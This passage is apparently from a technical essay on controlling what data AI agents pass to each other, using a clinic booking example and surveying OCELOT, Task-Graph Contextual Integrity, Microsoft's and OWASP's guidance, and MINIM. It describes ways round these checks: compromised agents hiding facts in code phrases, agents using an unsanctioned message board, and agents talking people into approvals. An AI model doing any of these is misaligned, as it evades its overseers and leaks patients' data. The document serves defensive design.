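
Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, treat cumulative disclosure as spending. Each task has a budget, measured by how much the releases improve a recipient's best guess at a secret:

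L = log₂(max P(s | view) / max P(s)).

Here s is a possible value of the secret, P(s) is its probability before any release, and P(s | view) is its probability once the recipient has seen everything released so far. Each maximum is over all possible values of s. One bit of leakage doubles the chance that the best guess is right. If a patient could have any of 16 equally likely diagnoses, the scheduler starts with a one in 16 chance of guessing the right one, and four bits of leakage would raise that chance to certainty.

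A language model reads each proposed release, marks the sensitive parts and suggests what to do with them. It can suggest releasing a detail unchanged, making it less precise, replacing it with a fixed phrase, blacking it out or dropping it. An ordinary program, the verifier, then checks the suggestion and looks up its cost in a table. It multiplies the cost by one, two or four, depending on how far the system trusts the recipient. The release goes ahead only if

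cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₖ ≤ B,

where k is the number of releases so far, including this one, and B is the budget. If the release would exceed the budget, the verifier tries less precise versions.

In Xie and Li's illustration, an agent has a budget of 4 bits for booking a flight. The flight-search service needs no personal details, so searching uses none of the budget. The airline needs the passenger's name, which uses 1.2 bits, and date of birth, which uses 1.4, leaving 1.4. If the system trusted the airline less and counted each detail double, the two would use 5.2 bits, which is over the budget. The airline needs both details exactly, so the verifier couldn't make them less precise and would refuse or ask the user.

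The verifier applies its own rules, so it doesn't depend on the language model to label every passage correctly. When those rules flag a passage that the model failed to mark, the verifier treats the passage as unsafe to share and normally removes it. An attacker who fools the model will therefore usually cause a false block instead of a leak. In tests with attacks written to fool the model, mislabelled data got past the verifier's checks 1.7% of the time.

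On 500 synthetic tasks, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits on average and completed 91.3% of the tasks. Two filters that judge each release separately leaked about 2 bits and completed 86% to 87%. CaMeL, which can only allow or refuse a release, leaked 0.52 bits but completed 62.3%. In longer runs, the two filters used up 4 bits between the 18th and 24th steps, while OCELOT's leakage levelled off at about 1 bit. OCELOT added 18.3% to the running time.

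Being able to release a less precise version seems to have helped more than the budget did. When Xie and Li added a budget to a system that could only release or block, it leaked 1.42 bits and completed 78.4% of tasks. OCELOT, with simple rules in place of its trained language model, leaked 1.07 bits and completed 81.9%. At the clinic, a less precise release could tell the scheduler "two-hour visit" instead of refusing to tell it about an infusion.

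OCELOT never exceeded its budget, as its arithmetic guarantees. Whether the budget limits what can actually be inferred depends on the table's estimates of how much each release reveals. Xie and Li made these estimates by having two language models guess the secrets. When they tried stronger models, 7.9% of releases revealed more than estimated. The excess was usually small, and a safety margin covered much of it.

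Running this system would also take a lot of preparation. For each type of task, Xie and Li's procedure includes having an expert draft rules, checking them against at least 100 realistic runs, and spending at least 20 hours trying to break them. For a task without its own rules, the verifier can only black out or drop sensitive details, so the clinic couldn't answer an insurer's unexpected question about a diagnosis.

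The budget also resets with each task, but the infusion patient's bookings are spread over months, so the clinic would have to carry her total forward from one request to the next. A regular patient would then eventually use up any fixed budget. OCELOT also deducts more from the budget when the recipient is less trusted, but it doesn't determine where that recipient will send the data next.

### Judging the whole route

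Wu and colleagues consider the onward route as well as the recipient's history in their method, Task-Graph Contextual Integrity. It starts from a task graph,

G = (V, E, τ, π),

where V is the set of agents, E is the set of planned hand-offs, τ(v) is the task of agent v, and π(e) is the rule for hand-off e. At the clinic, V contains the orchestrator and the three workers. The rule for a hand-off to the scheduler might be "use these details only to arrange the appointment". A hand-off belongs in E only if the plan calls for it, even if the two agents could contact each other anyway.

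The system also adds each delivery to a record, Dₜ(v), of what agent v has received by step t. The record covers only the channels the system monitors, so it omits anything the agent learned elsewhere.

A judge model then considers a single transfer,

CI(⟨d, u, v, a, ρ(e)⟩ | Dₜ(v)),

where d is the person the information is about, u is the sender, v is the recipient and a is the type of information. The last item, ρ(e), combines the rule for the hand-off with the recipient's task. These are Nissenbaum's five parameters, with the task included in the transmission principle. The answer is 1 if the transfer is appropriate, given what v already knows, and 0 if it isn't.

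The judge's instructions are to decide whether the recipient may have the information, even if that information alone won't complete the recipient's task. It must treat any commands inside the data as data. It returns a verdict, reason codes from a fixed list and the rules it applied, without writing out its reasoning.

Finally, the system checks the whole planned route before releasing anything:

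TGCI = ⋀ CI(⟨d, u, v, a, ρ(e)⟩ | Dₜ(v)), taken over every hand-off e = (u, v) in E_P.

P is the planned route from the source of the data, and E_P contains the transfers along it, including the first release. The symbol ⋀ means "and", so TGCI is 1 only if every transfer passes, and 0 otherwise.

During a decision, the system treats approved items as already delivered so that the judge can notice when two items in the same batch would be revealing together. This is safe only if knowing more never makes a new disclosure more acceptable, which isn't always true. If the insurance checker already knows a diagnosis, naming the treatment may tell it nothing new. A judge might therefore approve the treatment because the diagnosis has been approved, even if the diagnosis never arrives. The judge's instructions are meant to prevent this by stating that history can't authorise a transfer.

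### Where to stop the appointment type

Suppose the clinic lets its scheduler brief the notifier directly, and the orchestrator asks the record store for an appointment type, "two-hour infusion". The scheduler and the insurance checker are allowed to have it, but the notifier isn't. Wu and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. Full-Scope mode blocks the item at the source if the judge forbids any transfer on the route. Auto-Region mode passes the item along the route but removes it before the first forbidden transfer.

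| Planned transfer | Judge's verdict | Full-Scope | Auto-Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record store to orchestrator | Appropriate | Blocked | Released |
| Orchestrator to scheduler | Appropriate | Not sent | Released |
| Orchestrator to insurance checker | Appropriate | Not sent | Released |
| Scheduler to notifier | Inappropriate | Not sent | Removed from the message |

Full-Scope protects the patient from the notifier, but it also blocks the data that the scheduler needs to set the slot length and the insurance checker needs to confirm that the plan pays. It would block nearly everything at this clinic because the orchestrator fetches the data and all three workers come after it. As with broadcasting, only the patient's name could enter. Full-Scope would suit the clinic better if each worker fetched its own data, because the route would then include only the agents that come after that worker.

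In Auto-Region mode, the scheduler can book the infusion, but a gate checks its messages to the notifier. The gate splits each message into sentences or similar units and looks for the exact words it has to remove. Two small local models then look for sentences that express the protected fact in other words. The gate removes what it finds and checks the rest again. If it can't safely separate the protected fact from the rest of the message, it blocks the whole message.

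The scheduler's wording therefore matters. If it writes "The visit is on Tuesday at three. It is an infusion", the gate can remove the second sentence. If it writes "The infusion is on Tuesday at three", the gate may remove the new time too, leaving the patient without a useful reminder.

The gate checks a message only if there is something to remove from that hand-off. It lets other planned messages through unchecked, and the system blocks messages between agents that the plan doesn't connect. This saves a good deal of checking, but a sensitive fact that the judge never assessed could pass unnoticed.

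### What the benchmark found

Wu and colleagues tested both modes on their own benchmark, MAPLE-Bench. It has 48 workflows in healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life, each arranged as a chain, a tree and a branching network, for a total of 144 cases. In every case, the agents answer five multiple-choice questions using stored facts. For example, one fact lists when a patient can take a call, another lists the times the service offers, and only Thursday at 15:30 appears in both. The agents need only seven of the 30 stored facts to answer the questions.

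The researchers compared the two modes with three simpler arrangements. The first had no protection. The second used a history-aware check that judged each item once, when it left storage, considering what information the first recipient already had. The third judged every transfer as it happened. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the judge on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Different items exposed to compromised agents | Questions answered correctly |
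|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 80.97% |
| History-aware check at release | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.26% |
| Check at every transfer | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.69% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.00% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.92% |

Full-Scope cut unauthorised disclosures by 96% compared with no protection, but lowered accuracy by three points. Auto-Region lowered accuracy by only one point. The arrangement of the agents made little difference to either mode, although none of the three arrangements has a central orchestrator that fetches everything for its workers, like the clinic's.

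The judge used an average of 133,100 tokens in Auto-Region mode and 144,500 in Full-Scope, more than the simpler checks in both cases. Full-Scope blocks more items at the source, so the agents make extra requests for data, which the judge must also assess. These figures exclude the small models in the gate, which run locally.

Accuracy depended heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 both did the tasks and judged the transfers, accuracy fell from 81.04% without protection to 68.40% with Auto-Region and 62.22% with Full-Scope. The agents were the same as before, so the weaker judge must have withheld more of what they needed. Full-Scope is especially sensitive to such mistakes because a single refusal blocks the item for everyone. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing each legitimate transfer, an item with four such transfers ahead of it would have about a 19% chance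 of being blocked.

### Why does foresight beat checking every transfer?

A perfect judge at every transfer would stop the scheduler's message to the notifier as reliably as a judge that had foreseen the message. But the check at every transfer let through about four times as many disclosures as Auto-Region and ten times as many as Full-Scope. Transitive disclosures were again the largest group.

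Wu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but a fallible judge probably does worse when it has to make the same decision repeatedly. Suppose it wrongly approves one bad transfer in ten, and the scheduler mentions the infusion in five messages. If the judge's errors are independent, at least one message will get through 41% of the time. A single decision made in advance would be wrong only 10% of the time. The advance decision may also be easier, because the judge sees the item as recorded, before an agent has reworded it or mixed it with other facts. In Auto-Region the gate still has to inspect every message on the forbidden hand-off, but it only has to find a particular fact that the judge has already ruled out.

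Counting every disclosure exaggerates the gap somewhat because it includes repeats. If the scheduler told the notifier about the infusion five times, that would count as five disclosures. Without repeats, the check at every transfer exposed about three times as many different items to compromised agents as Auto-Region did, and six times as many as Full-Scope did.

### What could go wrong outside the benchmark

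The task graph stays fixed while the agents work, and Wu and colleagues leave replanning for later research. Many orchestrators choose each step only once the previous one has returned a result. If the insurer asks for a diagnosis halfway through, the clinic may need to send it somewhere that wasn't in the plan. The system would then have to draw a new graph and judge the route again. By then, some agents may already hold data that the new route makes risky.

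All the people and data in MAPLE-Bench are fictitious, and the researchers wrote the policies that define an unauthorised disclosure. The judge receives the applicable rules with each transfer, so the benchmark tests whether the judge can apply rules it is given. The clinic would still have to write its own rules. Wu and colleagues accept that their policies may be incomplete or reflect a particular culture, and they don't present them as universal norms.

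Each of the benchmark's test cases for cumulative disclosure has two pairs of facts, and the facts in each pair are revealing together. A pattern that emerges over six bookings is harder to describe in advance, and the judge might approve each booking separately.

Wu and colleagues also assume that agents have no hidden channels. A compromised scheduler and a compromised notifier could use "see you soon" as code for chemotherapy, and nothing in the phrase would lead the judge or the gate to block it.

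Wu and colleagues didn't run the two closest rival systems, OCELOT and CAMP, because neither had a public version. They used the history-aware check instead, but it isn't a copy of either system and can't make a detail less precise, as OCELOT can. In their published example, their own judge can only release an item exactly or block it, so it couldn't send the scheduler "two-hour visit" instead of "two-hour infusion".

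## How is such a layer built into a working system?

A control layer can combine permissions, labels and a judge model. Permissions and labels take little compute to check and give the same result every time, so they should come first, and the judge should be used only for messages that they can't settle. Researchers have tested these parts separately, but apparently not all together.

### One message to the notifier

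Suppose the clinic's patient is moving a blood test. The orchestrator has booked Tuesday at three and writes to the notifier: "Text her that the blood test is now on Tuesday at three. She shouldn't eat after nine that morning. Keep it short, because her new tablets make her drowsy." It attaches placeholders for her name and phone number.

The code that delivers messages holds this one and identifies the sender, the recipient and the task, which is to confirm a changed appointment. It takes these details from the system's own records, because a compromised agent could write anything in a message. It also looks up where the notifier's output goes, in this case to the messaging company.

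Next, the layer checks the grant. If the clinic had revoked it, the layer would refuse the message without reading it. Here the grant is active and covers her name, her phone number and the new time, so the layer can fill in both placeholders on delivery.

The written text is harder to check. Because of label creep, a strict label check would block every sentence the orchestrator writes, so the layer treats the text as unclear and sends it to the judge. This is safe only if the judge can't overrule a fixed rule. If the orchestrator had attached a placeholder for the diagnosis, the layer would not have filled it in, even if the judge had approved the message.

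The judge receives the text, the notifier's task, the onward route, the clinic's rules and a list of the information the notifier already has. It gives each passage a code from a fixed list, and an ordinary program turns the codes into actions.

| Passage | Judge's finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday at three" | Needed and permitted | Release |
| "the blood test" | More precise than the task requires | Generalise to "your appointment" |
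| "shouldn't eat after nine" | Useful to the patient, but suggests a medical test | Ask the patient |
| "her new tablets make her drowsy" | Reveals medication, not needed | Redact |

The patient is still in the chat, so the layer uses the clinic's prewritten wording to ask her whether the text may include eating instructions even though it goes through an outside company. If she agrees, her permission covers only this text. If she doesn't answer within a few minutes, the text goes out without the instructions and the orchestrator gives them to her in the chat.

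The layer checks the edited message again before delivering it, since removing "her new tablets" but leaving "drowsy" would still reveal something. It then records the sender, the recipient, the task, the version of the rules, the codes and the actions, but not the text of the message. Finally, it adds what it delivered to its list of the information the notifier has.

The notifier's reply form allows only "sent" or "failed", so a fixed rule can check it. If most other hand-offs also used forms, the judge would have to check only free text sent to an agent that isn't cleared for everything the sender has read.

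### How often would it stop a clean run?

In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, the full detection system wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. One source of such errors is an ordinary ticket number that looks like a US social security number. If the clinic used this system on five clean hand-offs and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be

1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵ ≈ 0.22,

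or about 22% of clean runs. Errors may not be independent, because the same harmless phrase could trigger an alarm at every hand-off. In the extreme case, only 4.8% of clean runs would be affected, but the layer would stop each of them five times.

The clinic could make the detector less sensitive. El Yagoubi and colleagues tried several thresholds for how closely a passage must match a sensitive field before it counts as a leak. The last column of the table shows the five-message calculation applied to their results.

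| Threshold | Clean passages flagged | Leaks missed | Clean runs stopped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.4% | 2.8% | 48% |
| 0.72 (their choice) | 4.8% | 7.4% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 2.1% | 14.6% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 21.3% | 6% |

The highest threshold stops far fewer clean runs but misses about a fifth of leaks. These figures are approximate because the calibration set had only 100 clean passages.

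Sending fewer messages to the judge may work better. Pattern rules without a language model flagged only 0.2% of clean passages. If the clinic applied these rules to four messages and the full system to one, the chance of a false block would fall to

1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.952 ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6% of clean runs. With two messages going to the full system, it would be 9.9%.

However, the pattern rules catch only 18% of leaks, compared with 93% for the full system. If the clinic sent a random fifth of its messages to the full system and the rest to the pattern rules, it would catch about a third of leaks. If that fifth contained 90% of the leaks, it would catch about 86%. The value of the saving therefore depends on how well the clinic can tell which messages are risky, which nobody has measured for a system like this one.

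Choosing the right messages to read would also make the alarms more reliable. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages leak. If the full system read all 1,000, it would stop about 47 leaks and 46 clean messages, so about half the stops would be mistakes. If it read only the riskiest 200, which included 45 of the leaks, it would stop about 42 leaks and 7 clean messages. The real error rate would probably be higher, because the messages that reach the judge are the difficult ones. A false alarm needn't end the task, though, if the layer removes a phrase instead of blocking the whole message.

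### The Agent Orchestration Control Layers draft

Some published designs already contain parts of this arrangement. *Agent Orchestration Control Layers (AOCL) Protocol* (Cowles, 2026) proposes eleven layers through which an orchestrator would pass every request. It is one person's experimental Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and its August 2026 version expires in March 2027.

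The layers put the request into a common format, identify who is asking, answer simple requests directly, apply policy, plan the work, fetch context, prepare instructions, delegate, verify the results, assemble the reply and write an audit record. The policy layer can restrict tools and models, filter content and require human approval, but it runs before the system has planned the work or fetched the context. At the clinic, it would have to apply its rules before anyone knew what the notifier would receive.

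A later layer redacts data before the orchestrator delegates, using rules that depend on the identity behind the request, not on which agent will receive the data. In Cowles's example, the system hides social security and credit-card numbers when the user's role is "operator". If the clinic hid the insurance number this way to keep it from the notifier, the insurance checker wouldn't get it either. Cowles's sample hand-off also gives the worker a reference to a snapshot of the run's context, but the draft doesn't specify how much of the snapshot the worker may read.

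AOCL therefore examines data but has no step for deciding whether to release it to each receiving agent. The clinic could add such a step, because a layer can be code, a language model or both, and every hand-off message already lists the sender, the recipient and the purpose. The step fits naturally after the orchestrator prepares its instructions and before it delegates.

Whenever the orchestrator skips layers, the draft requires it to record who asked, which layers it skipped and which rule allowed it. An auditor should be able to reconstruct exactly which checks ran. Cowles advises against letting anyone skip the identity and policy layers in a live system.

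### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source set of security tools for running agents. The *Agent Control Specification* describes the toolkit's policy component, which is in public preview. The software that runs an agent consults this component at eight points: when the agent starts and ends a session, when it receives input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final output.

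None of the eight points is specifically for hand-offs, but a developer can use some of them to check hand-offs. If an orchestrator calls its workers as tools, the check before each tool call can inspect the briefing. If agents broadcast their messages, the check that runs before the notifier's model can remove a diagnosis from that model's context. The component can allow an action, allow it with a warning, deny it, refer it to a person or transform the content, for example by redacting it. It can therefore examine released data, provided the developer connects it to every hand-off and writes suitable rules.

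Microsoft illustrates the need for this with a password-like token that lets an agent post to Slack. The token is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, and ordinary access control doesn't account for what the agent has read. In the new component, classifiers and judge models can supply evidence, but the decision follows a fixed policy, much as in the clinic's design. Microsoft's worked example is a simpler check that looks at the recipient's address and blocks an agent's email to anyone outside the company, whatever the email contains.

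The component stores nothing between checks, so its decisions are easy to reproduce. But the surrounding software has to supply the data labels and the agent's history every time. If the clinic's software left out the scheduler's earlier bookings, the component couldn't connect "every third Tuesday" with "two-hour infusion".

A proposal on the toolkit's GitHub page, issue 2797, would add a running record for each workflow. The record would hold the labels of everything the workflow has handled, the highest sensitivity it has reached and a list of restrictions that can only grow. Some rules would name types of data that are more sensitive together than apart. If no rule covered a combination of several categories, the combination would go to review. A worker would inherit all the restrictions of the agent that delegated to it.

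In the proposal's example, a customer's name, renewal status, product usage and a few financial indicators are each fairly harmless, but together they show that the customer may be in financial trouble. The clinic could write a similar rule for booking patterns and appointment types. But the first version wouldn't combine records from separate sessions, so it would miss the infusion patient, whose bookings are weeks apart. It would also lose track of data that an agent paraphrased or saved in an unlabelled store.

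*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents the toolkit as a companion to Microsoft's Agent Framework, whose handoff mode broadcasts every message. Developers who use that mode have particular reason to check what each agent is about to read.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks, includes "insecure inter-agent communication" in its list for AI agents. OWASP (2025) gives the example of forged messages that misdirected whole groups of agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the risk as messages being forged, intercepted or manipulated because checks on identity or integrity are weak.

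*OWASP ASI07*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists remedies including signed messages, mutual authentication and protection against replaying old messages. Like A2A's signatures, these show that a message is genuine, not that its contents are appropriate. OWASP's drafters did consider contents, and its *Update ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* records that a contributor added a mention of data exposure between agents with different permission levels. Microsoft's one-line summary of the risk omits this exposure.

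OWASP comes closer to addressing over-sharing in a separate list for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. OWASP says shared, long-lived or overly broad context can expose sensitive information from one task, user or agent to another. Microsoft's *MCP10* describes a software company whose system confuses two customers' sessions and gives one customer's sales data to the other. Microsoft rates its Azure cloud platform's protections against this risk as partially implemented.

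Keeping sessions apart would solve that company's problem but not the clinic's, because the clinic's orchestrator and notifier work on the same patient's request. The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* recommends isolating memory between users and sessions, which has the same limitation. It also recommends cleaning data before storing it in memory, which would help the clinic too.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms can provide places to run safety policies. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. The standard is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials. Such a standard could give the clinic's release check a place to run on different platforms, but the clinic would still have to write the check.

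### Does the layer become a privacy risk itself?

The layer's access to private data is a bigger problem if the judge model runs on another company's servers, because the clinic then sends that company the patient's diagnosis to find out whether the notifier may have it. A clinic may accept this if it already trusts the company with its patients' data. Otherwise, it can run the judge on its own computers.

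Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, tested local filtering for an agent that operates a computer. To help write an email, such an agent might send everything on the user's screen to a remote model, including a login code in an unrelated notification. MINIM runs on the user's device. For each item on the screen, it predicts a necessity score n and a sensitivity score s, both from 0 to 10, and then applies fixed rules:

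- If n < 1, it removes the item.
- If n ≥ 1 and s ≥ 5, it keeps the item but replaces sensitive details with a placeholder.
- If n ≥ 1 and s < 5, it keeps the item unchanged.

Yu and colleagues tested MINIM on 662 cases built from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages. It cut unnecessary exposure of sensitive material to 10.1% of what the full screen would reveal, while keeping 94.9% of the items the task needed. General-purpose language models given suitable instructions exposed 19% to 31%. The largest of them, Llama 3.3 70B, exposed the most, so a local filter doesn't have to be a big model.

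When Yu and colleagues removed sensitive items instead of using placeholders, the share of needed items that survived fell by 4.4 percentage points. This supports offering placeholders as a middle option between full release and refusal. There is less evidence that placeholders protect privacy. Showing the details in full raised measured exposure only from 10.10% to 10.14%, but the measure excludes sensitive details in items the task needs, and placeholders are mainly meant to hide those details.

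The clinic would need its own tests before relying on such a filter. Yu and colleagues checked whether the filter kept the needed items, but not whether agents then finished their tasks. They also filtered one agent's view of a screen rather than messages between agents, and didn't address hostile text or disclosures that add up over time.

Cowles recommends redacting the layer's audit records or protecting them as carefully as the original source, so that they don't leak sensitive information. By default, the records from Microsoft's policy component contain decisions, reason codes and timings, and leave out prompts, tool arguments and model output. But even a reason code can reveal too much. Anyone who reads "removed HIV result" in the log learns that the patient had an HIV test, so the clinic should record only "removed medical data".

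But a log without any text makes it hard to tell whether a block was a mistake. The clinic could encrypt the text of disputed messages and keep it for a few days, with access limited to the people who review them.

### Who writes the rules and answers the questions?

Somebody at the clinic has to decide what each worker may receive. The clinic can start with rules for its most common requests and block everything else by default, though this will cause more false blocks in the first weeks. It can then use the judge's unclear cases to find missing rules. If nearly every patient agrees to have eating instructions in a text, the clinic can ask for that permission once, when a patient signs up for reminders. Microsoft's policy files can build on other files, so a group of clinics could share a basic set of rules and let each clinic add its own.

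A trained filter also requires this work. Yu and colleagues had to produce necessity and sensitivity scores for screens covering 27 types of task, and they say that extending MINIM to further tasks mainly requires more examples scored in the same way. The clinic would need people to decide what counts as necessary, whether they write rules or assign scores.

Approvals can fail because people get tired of them or because an agent talks them into saying yes. OWASP's 2025 list describes confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions, and Yu and colleagues say that having people filter data doesn't scale well to autonomous agents. The clinic should therefore ask for approval rarely and leave the agent's arguments out of the request. A good request shows the exact words, the recipient and what happens if the person refuses. When possible, the layer should send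 a safer version of the message without asking. For example, it can leave eating instructions out of a text to the patient if she has already read them in the chat.

### Routes the layer doesn't cover

The layer can check only the messages that pass through it, and agents may find other routes, such as the unsanctioned message board that the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving each worker access only to the services it needs, and by treating any file, calendar or database shared by two workers as a channel between them. If the scheduler can write notes in a calendar that the notifier can read, the layer has to check those notes too.

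To look for routes it has overlooked, the clinic can also add a fictitious patient with a unique marker in the diagnosis field, run ordinary requests, and search every log, store and outgoing text for the marker. Finding it in the notifier's messages would reveal a gap, but not finding it wouldn't rule one out, because the search misses anything an agent has reworded.
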